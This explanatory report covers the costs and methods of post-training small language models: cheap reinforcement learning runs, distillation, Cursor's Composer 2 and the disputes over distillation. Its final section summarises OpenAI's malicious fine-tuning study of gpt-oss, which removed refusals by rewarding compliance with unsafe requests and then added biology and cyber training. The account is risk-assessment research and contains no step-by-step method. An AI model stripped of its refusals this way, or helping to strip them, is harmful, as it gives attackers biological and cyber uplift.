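In the description of its conference session *How a 4B Model Beat GPT at Agentic Retrieval*, the data company Databricks claims that another model of 4 billion parameters beats much larger frontier models at searching a specialised collection of documents. Databricks is describing its own product, but it is candid about the main difficulty, which is obtaining hard questions whose answers are in the documents. It built a system to generate them.

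### From $9 to $4.71

The cheapest training runs come from research on mathematics, where problems with known answers are available for free. Two projects, Tina in April 2025 and PocketRL in November 2026, each reported a training run that cost under $10.

| | Tina | PocketRL |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
| Starting model | A small model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
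| Hardware | Two L40S data-centre cards | One RTX 5090 consumer graphics card |
| Price | $9 | $4.71 |
| AIME 2024, before and after | 23.3% to 43.3% | 10.8% to 23.9% |

Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) used a low-rank adapter in *Tina*. Their $9 covers $8 for training up to the best-scoring checkpoint and $1 for evaluating it. Training and testing all the checkpoints in the same run cost $31, and all the experiments in the paper cost $526, including the trials used to find which datasets and settings worked. Picking the best of several checkpoints by benchmark score inflates the result a little, especially on a contest with 30 problems, where 43.3% means 13 correct answers.

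*PocketRL* (Chung and Du, 2026) reduces the memory needed for training. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 113 gigabytes for the model's parameters and the associated training data structures, more than the 32 gigabytes on an RTX 5090. Half of this holds running averages of the gradient, which indicates how each parameter should change. PocketRL stores the gradient compressed along 128 directions fitted to the data passing through each layer. In tests on a smaller model, these directions kept about 45% of the gradient's squared size, compared with 7% for random directions.

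Another large share of the memory normally holds a high-precision copy of every parameter, because rounding would otherwise erase very small updates. PocketRL keeps the low-precision parameters and stores each one's rounding error in four extra bits, so small updates can build up over many steps. Together the two techniques reduce the memory requirement to 18 gigabytes. The run took 7.3 hours at a rental price of about 65 cents an hour.

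The fall from $9 to $4.71 understates the technical progress, since PocketRL's model is nearly five times larger and Chung and Du trained it without restricting the changes to a small adapter. A better comparison is with six earlier models built from the same Qwen base. Chung and Du estimate that those cost between $54 and $1,077 to train at late-2026 rental prices. The six averaged 42.1% on six mathematics tests, and PocketRL's model scored 43.0%. The price of reaching a similar score from the same base therefore fell by a factor of at least eleven.

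Neither project matched frontier performance, though. PocketRL's model scored 12.5% on AIME25, while VibeThinker-1.5B scored 74.4% after post-training that cost over a thousand times as much. Part of this gap comes from PocketRL's limit of 3,000 tokens per answer. Tina's higher scores depend heavily on DeepSeek's earlier distillation, which Wang and colleagues got for free.

The base model is the largest item missing from both prices. PocketRL's run had 500 steps with 128 answers each, or 64,000 answers. If every answer had reached the 3,000-token limit, the run would have processed 192 million tokens, and writing the answers and training on them would have taken roughly 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP. Pre-training the base model took about 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming 18 trillion tokens, as for VibeThinker's base. Alibaba therefore used at least 70,000 times as much compute as Chung and Du.

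Chung and Du's $4.71 also leaves out evaluation, idle time and storage, and it covers only one of three runs with different random seeds. They gave an AI agent the goal of training a competitive 7-billion-parameter model on one RTX 5090, and the agent found both memory-saving methods and wrote the first version of the code. Chung and Du then repeated and extended its experiments. The price excludes both the agent's search and their own work.

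The low prices are realistic for somebody who copies a finished recipe and can skip most of these development costs, but they understate the cost of specialising a model in something new. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives a fuller breakdown of costs for a model that searches for information and writes research reports, a task without simple right answers. The total was about $1,700, covering $180 for calls to other models, 3 chip-hours of supervised fine-tuning and 750 chip-hours of reinforcement learning. A rival model with almost the same average score cost more than $30,000. A similar breakdown for Bridgewater's tasks would also have to include the time of professional investors.

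### Composer 2, an expensive specialist

Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor, released a programming model called Composer 2 in March 2026. Its launch announcement did not mention that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) reports that Moonshot's employees found out by examining Composer 2. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base, and Moonshot confirmed it in a statement reproduced by software developer Simon Willison (2026).

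The evidence about compute is less direct. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said that about a quarter of the compute came from the base model and the rest from Cursor. The Decoder reports this as a quarter of the *pre-training*, while others have taken it to mean a quarter of the total. Cursor supplied most of the total on either reading, because if Moonshot did only a quarter of the pre-training, Cursor did the other three quarters and all the reinforcement learning. That conclusion matters for Cursor's legal position under the EU's one-third rule, but it depends on one employee's rough figure.

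Cursor's account of the training makes a large share plausible. Cursor first continued the pre-training on a large dataset, mostly of code. It then applied reinforcement learning in simulated sessions of its editor, where the model could search a codebase, edit files and run commands. This required chips in three regions and a system able to run hundreds of thousands of virtual computers per cluster. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion for each token, so every trillion tokens of further pre-training takes about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than all the known compute used for VibeThinker-1.5B.

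In the results below, the figures in brackets are the developers' own. The others come from Cursor's tests, except Claude's 58.0, which is from the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |

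Composer 2 gained most on CursorBench, a private test that Cursor built from its own engineers' work. Cursor has good reasons for using a private test, since public problems leak into training data and are usually much smaller than real jobs. The median CursorBench task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two popular public tests. But Cursor also trained the model to work in the same editor, which gives it an advantage on this test. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public collection of software bugs, Composer 2 scored less than a point above the result Moonshot reported for the untuned Kimi K2.5. Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, gives stronger evidence of improvement, although GPT-5.4 still scored higher, even with five tasks counted as failures because OpenAI's safety filters blocked them.

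An outside ranking supports Cursor's broader claim to have reached the frontier in programming. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked the successor, Composer 2.5, third on its index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. In its announcement, *Composer 2.5*, Cursor says it is training its next model, which is significantly larger, from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

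## DeepSeek-R1's distilled models and the source of their skill

Tina's $9 run started from a small model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, and VibeThinker's training data probably included solutions by DeepSeek's models. In both cases, someone else had paid to develop part of the skill. The small models that DeepSeek released alongside R1 in January 2025 make it possible to trace where such skill comes from. They are old by late 2026 standards, but they are still useful because DeepSeek compared reinforcement learning with distillation on the same base model and published the results.

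### Two ways to train the same base model

The base was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion parameters. In one experiment, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly for more than 10,000 steps, using problems in mathematics, programming and science. In the other experiment, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base on 800,000 samples generated with R1, going through them two or three times, and used no reinforcement learning at all. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores:

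| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

Distillation also took far less compute than reinforcement learning to train the student. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of data. Two or three passes through that data take 1.5 to 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP, or roughly 700 to 3,200 hours on one H800 chip at ordinary efficiency, which costs $1,400 to $6,500 at $2 an hour. DeepSeek's cost table leaves out the reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter model. However, a run of about the same length on R1-Zero, which has 37 billion active parameters, took 101,000 chip-hours with the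 same number of answers per step.

Distillation worked better than training the smaller model with reinforcement learning, mainly because the smaller model did not have to discover good solutions itself. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes occasionally, and R1's solutions often included steps that a smaller model seldom takes unprompted, such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach. Fine-tuning also gives the model a target for each of the thousands of tokens in a solution, whereas reinforcement learning gives it one score for the whole attempt.

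In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the performance of models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters on AIME problems, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek made progress only after moving to larger base models.

A later test shows that a small model does not always need a teacher. DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B with about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Alibaba had released this base model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, so it could not have learned reasoning from o1's outputs. After the training, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Still, R1's distilled model of the same size, built on a slightly newer base, scored 55.5%.

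Distillation and reinforcement learning also work together. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to its distilled models, though it expected this to improve them substantially. Tina later applied it to the smallest one for a few dollars.

### How much of R1 the students kept

DeepSeek fine-tuned six base models on the same 800,000 samples. Four came from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family.

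| Student | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

Since the distilled models were trained on the same data, most of the differences between them must come from the base models. Size clearly matters, but so does earlier training, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was no better at AIME than a Qwen model a fifth of its size.

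How much a student lost also depended on the benchmark. The smallest one, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 13 points below R1 on MATH-500, but 51 points below it on AIME and 49 on LiveCodeBench. It beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at mathematics. DeepSeek called it remarkable that so small a model could beat the best closed models, but neither of these two reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1, which does, had already reached 79.2% on AIME 2024. The smallest student was well behind GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench and GPQA-Diamond, although it had a higher rating on problems from Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests.

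Epoch AI used these models to estimate how much pre-training compute distillation can replace. The saving was several orders of magnitude on MATH but only several-fold on GPQA-Diamond. Epoch AI guesses that the saving is also several-fold for a broad range of abilities, based on evidence it calls patchy. Part of that evidence is that Olmo 3, an open model, beat others of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of Olmo 3's training, so six-fold is an upper bound on the saving from distillation. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities, but it expects much bigger savings for a single narrow skill. This fits the uneven scores of VibeThinker, which came close to frontier models in contests but trailed them in science.

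### Grading the student's own attempts

A student model that learns only from a teacher's finished solutions gets few examples of how to continue after its own mistakes, because the teacher rarely makes them. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes this as learning in situations the teacher often encounters rather than those the student does.

On-policy distillation avoids the problem by having the student write its own attempt and the teacher grade every token of it. *Muted Distillation* (2026) and *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) both give the score of a token as

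score = log p_teacher − log p_student

where p_teacher and p_student are the probabilities that the two models assign to that token, given everything the student has written so far. Bridgewater's drift penalty used the same two quantities, but its teacher was an earlier copy of the same model. Here the teacher is usually a stronger one.

Suppose a student works out 12 × 15 by writing "120 + 50 = 170". The second number should be 60. With made-up probabilities, and counting each number as one token, the scores might be:

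| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.90 | 0.99 | +0.10 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.01 | −3.69 |
| 170 | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.06 |

The mistake itself receives the large penalty. The final 170 is also wrong, but it receives almost no penalty because it is the correct sum of 120 and 50. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong score would have penalised all three tokens equally.

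The method penalises a student for writing what the teacher would not write, but not for leaving out some of the teacher's approaches. A student can therefore end up with a narrower range of solutions than its teacher.

The compute savings look large. Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that a mathematics model reached 70% on AIME 2024 in 1,800 chip-hours instead of 17,920. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) attributes a similar result to Alibaba, whose report on its Qwen3 models said the method achieved better scores than reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the compute. The ratios are so similar that both may come from the same experiment, so they should not count as independent confirmations. NVIDIA has since used the method on a much larger scale, with more than ten specialised teacher models for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

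Neither figure includes training the teacher. Ordinary distillation needs only the teacher's text, while on-policy distillation needs the probability that the teacher would have given to each of the student's tokens. A chat service that returns only text does not supply these probabilities, so on-policy distillation suits developers who own the teacher or can download it.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

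If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, the base model sets the limit on what a cheap run can achieve. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, which Weibo also used to choose its checkpoints. When each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 2% of attempts and another in 1%. After reinforcement learning it solves the first in 90% of attempts and the second never. The averages over the two problems are:

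| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45.0% | 50.0% |

On a single attempt the trained model is 30 times as good, yet given 256 attempts it solves fewer problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt or a few, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

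A model that makes many attempts may reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. They also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers, and concluded that it could readily have written them. By contrast, the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that distillation brings in reasoning patterns from the teacher model.

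Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. The paper *ProRL* argued that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand the set of problems a model can solve. In 2026 several groups looked more closely at which problems a model becomes able to solve and which it can no longer solve.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning made some of them solvable but made a larger number of other problems unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. When the researchers restricted the training updates to the hardest problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Part of the first result may be chance. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time, so a very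 hard problem can look unsolvable. Chance explains the second result less easily.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a plausible explanation for the losses. They should fall mostly on problems that the base model rarely solves. If a model finds the right approach in 1% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts will miss it 85% of the time. Training may then settle on a wrong approach before a correct one earns a reward.

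*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) partly reconciles the two camps. A long solution works only if every step is right, so the success rates of the steps multiply. If a model gets each step of a 40-step problem right 80% of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 7,500 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 98%, it solves the problem 45% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach.

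In the most recent paper, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) agree with Yue and colleagues on the main point but differ on the numbers. They tested OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, at 13 training checkpoints. Its first-attempt accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta conclude that the model already had the knowledge. That is true for most problems, but the share it could not solve in 256 attempts fell from 5.5% to 3.1%, which counts against the view that training adds nothing. Their second test provides better evidence. It looked for signs inside the model that it could recognise a mistake in reasoning, and those signs grew no clearer during training.

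Together, the studies suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable, with some new ability on hard or long problems. In practice, reliability can matter as much as ability. If a program can check the answers, a user could run the base model 256 times and keep the attempt that works. But when answers are hard to check, a model that is right once in 256 attempts is nearly useless, so training it to be right half the time makes it far more useful.

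In June 2026 Hugh Zhang reported an experiment with a very weak base model, GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. Zhang fine-tuned it on a newer model's solutions and then applied reinforcement learning, after which it scored 24% on grade-school mathematics. Even such an old model can learn something from a modern one, but 24% is far below the 58.0% at which OLMo-2-1B started in Bangera and Gupta's study. The two projects used different data and methods, so the gap is only a rough measure of what better pre-training is worth. Zhang's final score also doesn't show what reinforcement learning would have achieved without the newer model's solutions.

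### The dispute over borrowed teachers

DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone could train other models on its outputs. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, but in 2026 several of them accused Chinese developers of distilling those models.

Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, about 25 times as many as it takes to distil R1. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that, in a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency and other American agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, and that Anthropic separately attributed campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese laboratories. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot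 of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the advisory the next day. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

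DeepSeek says that it trained V3, the base model for R1, only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and did not intentionally add text generated by OpenAI's models. But it acknowledges that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. If so, Tina's $9 paid for only the last step in a longer process. OpenAI's models wrote answers that reached the web, DeepSeek trained V3 on the web and turned it into R1, and it then used R1's solutions to train the small model that Tina started from.

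The ministry is right that borrowing is common. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points out that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models, as Cursor did with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot chose to publish Kimi's weights, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI object to what others have done with the outputs of closed models.

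EconoTimes notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation from American models has contributed to China's AI sector as a whole. Epoch AI doubts that distillation could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, partly because a model that reasons well in many settings also needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own. American companies could slow distillation by keeping their strongest models to themselves or offering them only to selected customers, but this would also keep the models from many legitimate users.

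### Adding the teacher to the account

The final training run can account for little of the compute behind a distilled model, as it does for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student. The first row assumes that the base model was trained on 18 trillion tokens, like the other Qwen2.5 models.

| Source of compute | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's pre-training of the base model | 6 × 32 billion parameters × 18 trillion tokens | about 3.5 × 10^24 |
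| DeepSeek's training of R1 | Epoch AI's estimate | about 4 × 10^24 |
| Writing the samples with R1 | 2 × 37 billion active parameters × 4 billion tokens | at least 3 × 10^20 |
| Fine-tuning the student | 6 × 32 billion parameters × 4 billion tokens × 2 or 3 passes | 1.5 to 2.3 × 10^21 |

The fine-tuning added less than 0.1% to the compute already in the base model. One possible remedy is to count the teacher's compute as part of the student's, which the European Commission's guidelines do not require. That would have made no difference here, because base, teacher and student together come to about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. R1 alone is at 40% of the threshold.

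With a larger teacher, the same remedy would cover too many models. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the training compute for OpenAI's o1 is 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If every student inherited that total, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that fails most AIME problems would face the same duties as o1. The inherited total would not measure how much the student had learned.

A threshold is more useful when it applies directly to the teacher model. The developer of a model above the threshold can test it for dangerous skills that students might inherit. While the model remains closed, the developer can also decide who uses it and watch for customers who collect outputs in bulk. A regulator can hold one large company to these duties much more easily than it can find thousands of small fine-tuning runs.

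This control stops working once the teacher's weights or a large set of its outputs become public. Four billion tokens are only about 16 gigabytes of text, so anyone can copy them, and the copies can't be recalled. Testing after release would still inform the public about the risk, but any decision to withhold the teacher has to come before release. The control also has to cover teachers below the compute threshold, since R1 was one.

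## OpenAI's test of gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity

Tests of an open-weight model as published may understate its danger, because hostile users can remove its refusals and teach it new skills. Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to do both in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this method malicious fine-tuning. Their results are some of the best evidence on whether a model below the main compute thresholds can gain a frontier model's dangerous abilities through narrow reinforcement learning.

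OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sorts dangerous abilities into levels. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The study's main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so a tuned model that equalled o3 would still have been slightly behind the frontier in that field.

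### A well-funded attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. OpenAI played the attacker using the reinforcement learning system it uses for its own reasoning models. This system is probably better than what most real attackers have.

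gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training it took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and at 40% of that speed the total is

2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

With 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, the total would be 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP, so the best estimate is 3 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 30% to 60% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The true figure may be lower. By the 6ND approximation, these totals imply about 100 to 200 trillion training tokens, three to five times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3, so the chips may have run at less than 40% of their rated speed. The true figure is unlikely to be above 10^25 FLOP, because the chips would have had to average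 67% of their rated speed even with 8-bit arithmetic.

At $2 per chip-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 chip-hours, about a quarter of the time that gpt-oss-120b took to train. The increase in training operations would be proportionally much smaller, because much of reinforcement learning is spent generating answers one token at a time, which uses the chips inefficiently. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on another language model, puts post-training at well below 10% of the chips' rated speed. Even at 10%, the attacker's 500,000 chip-hours would add about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3% to 6% of the original total.

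Wallace and colleagues do not report how much OpenAI spent on the tuning. The seven-figure budget is the imagined attacker's, and OpenAI may have spent a different amount.

### Biology

OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model's general scientific ability did not suffer. OpenAI then gave it further reinforcement learning on biology questions and on searching the web. It tested the result on four internal evaluations:

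| Evaluation | Task | Expert score | Tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions about unwritten laboratory know-how | 63% (strong individual expert), 80% (expert consensus) | Between the two expert scores, one point above o3 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median), 54% (higher benchmark) | Below both expert scores and o3 |
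| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (strong individual expert) | Below the experts and o3 |

The one-point lead on Tacit Knowledge is too small to mean much. In OpenAI's model card, o3 scores higher on that test, possibly because the study tested a version of gpt-oss from shortly before release and the card reports results for the final version.

OpenAI also ran four tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. The tests covered pathogens, common laboratory methods, virology troubleshooting and knowledge that only a few specialists have. On average, the tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528, an updated version of R1, with web browsing. In a wider assessment that included probing the model by hand, SecureBio rated it below o3 in overall reliability and depth.

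Training raised some of the biology scores substantially, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to web browsing and to the model no longer refusing. On Gryphon Free Response, for example, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. Removing the refusals makes a model much more useful to an attacker, but it only uncovers knowledge the model already had. OpenAI also tried to add a missing skill by training the model specifically to find errors in laboratory procedures, but the model still fell short of the experts.

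OpenAI also compared the tuned gpt-oss with R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking to see whether attackers could already get the same help from other open models. gpt-oss was generally the strongest, but it clearly led all three only on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI concluded that the release would add at most slightly to the biological abilities of open models.

This comparison favoured gpt-oss, since OpenAI did not tune the other models and mostly tested them without a browser. Treating all the models the same way would probably have narrowed the gap, which supports OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little. But it would also have shown that attackers could already do more with the rival models than is apparent from their scores.

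### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. A program can check whether the player found it, so the challenges suit reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained the model on 264 challenges, mostly from competitions, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

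The tuned model did slightly better than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored 3 points below o3. A challenge counted as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded.

More attempts would raise the score, but slowly. To estimate how slowly, Wallace and colleagues used a variant of the pass@k formula:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

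The added exponent, α, accounts for the fact that a model often fails repeatedly for the same reason. If α were 0.5, for example, 100 attempts would count as only 10 independent ones. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching a copy of some open-source code could fail that many times undetected, but someone trying to break into a live system probably could not.

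OpenAI also tested the models on five cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In each, the model has to plan an attack and carry out several linked steps, such as stealing a password and using it to reach another machine. Wallace and colleagues expect a human professional could complete all five. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored 0%. The study and the model card differ on whether any model succeeded with hints.

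The zeros suggest that the models could not yet carry out such attacks alone. They are weak evidence of the tuning's effect, because a model could improve and still score zero.

### Why specialised training added so little

VibeThinker-1.5B gained 70 points on AIME25 during post-training, but it started from a base model with little training in long reasoning. Before OpenAI's experiment, gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, science and using software tools, and it scored 92.5% on AIME25. The released model already had the easy gains, so the small effect of further training does not show that the earlier training had a small effect.

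Refusals and browsing explained most of the improvement in biology but made little difference in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused a task in the cybersecurity tests. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing produced useful information in only 4%.

Many of the remaining failures had little to do with cybersecurity. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, abandoned promising approaches or guessed the answer too early. Such mistakes do the most harm in long tasks, where one can ruin an otherwise correct attack. Training directly on the ranges might not have helped much, because without hints the models made no successful attempts that training could reinforce.

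OpenAI also tried distillation, fine-tuning gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, but this brought no improvement. Distillation had worked well for DeepSeek's small models because R1 was much stronger than their base models. The o3 precursor was only slightly better than gpt-oss, so gpt-oss had much less to learn from it.

In biology, missing knowledge may have been a larger obstacle. Without web search, gpt-oss-120b correctly answered only 16.8% of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA test. The smaller gpt-oss-20b answered 6.7%, although it was almost as good at contest mathematics. This fits Weibo's hypothesis that knowledge needs more parameters than reasoning does.

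The evidence is mixed on whether more biological data would help an attacker. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data in gpt-oss's pre-training. It had not done this for its closed model o4-mini, yet the two models performed similarly on biology tests. That suggests an attacker would gain little from adding such data back. However, OpenAI had also removed the most hazardous material, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that further pre-training on it might improve the model more than reinforcement learning did.

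Training rewards are also weaker in biology than in cybersecurity, because no program can confirm that a laboratory procedure would work. OpenAI had to reward correct answers to questions instead, and a model can improve at answering questions without improving as much at guiding someone through an experiment.

### Limits of the test

OpenAI had a commercial interest in releasing gpt-oss, and its own safety group decided that the tuned versions were below the High threshold. But OpenAI also asked outsiders to examine the method, including the non-profit evaluator METR (2025), which worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its published review. OpenAI limited the reviewers to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 suggestions, and OpenAI says it adopted nine.

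In response to the review, OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models' performance, and added training material closer to that test. But it refused to publish the scores at which it would rate a model High. It told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not reveal them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far either the tuned model or o3 was from High, though they know that the tuned model was weaker than o3 on most tests.

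METR also notes that OpenAI's test did not cover better-resourced actors. A biotechnology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the new weights, which an attacker could then use as a starting point. The attacker would spend little, but the model would already have had much more specialised training than OpenAI's test assumed.

Most of the biology tests asked harmless questions about skills that an attacker would need. This sensibly avoids dangerous experiments, but a high score doesn't prove that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help, and the model might still help with some other step even if it scores poorly. The cybersecurity training contained no real zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about). OpenAI also used simple tools, and a system that divides an attack among several copies of a model might have done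 better.

The comparison with o3 is now badly out of date. In September 2026 OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. This level applies when a model can independently find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended systems (Kovacs 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*). Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models are about six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. An attacker can therefore now start from much stronger models than gpt-oss.

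Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in July 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government evaluators found it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once it was given initial access. In a separate set of 41 tasks, it achieved no full exploits, while leading American models managed 20. In August 2025, none of the models in OpenAI's study could complete any of its cyber ranges unaided, though those ranges differed from the networks used to test Kimi K3.

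Wallace and colleagues warned that small open models might eventually reach High capability, and that comparing each release only with earlier ones could hide the danger. Ten releases, for example, could together help attackers a great deal even if each added little to what they already had.

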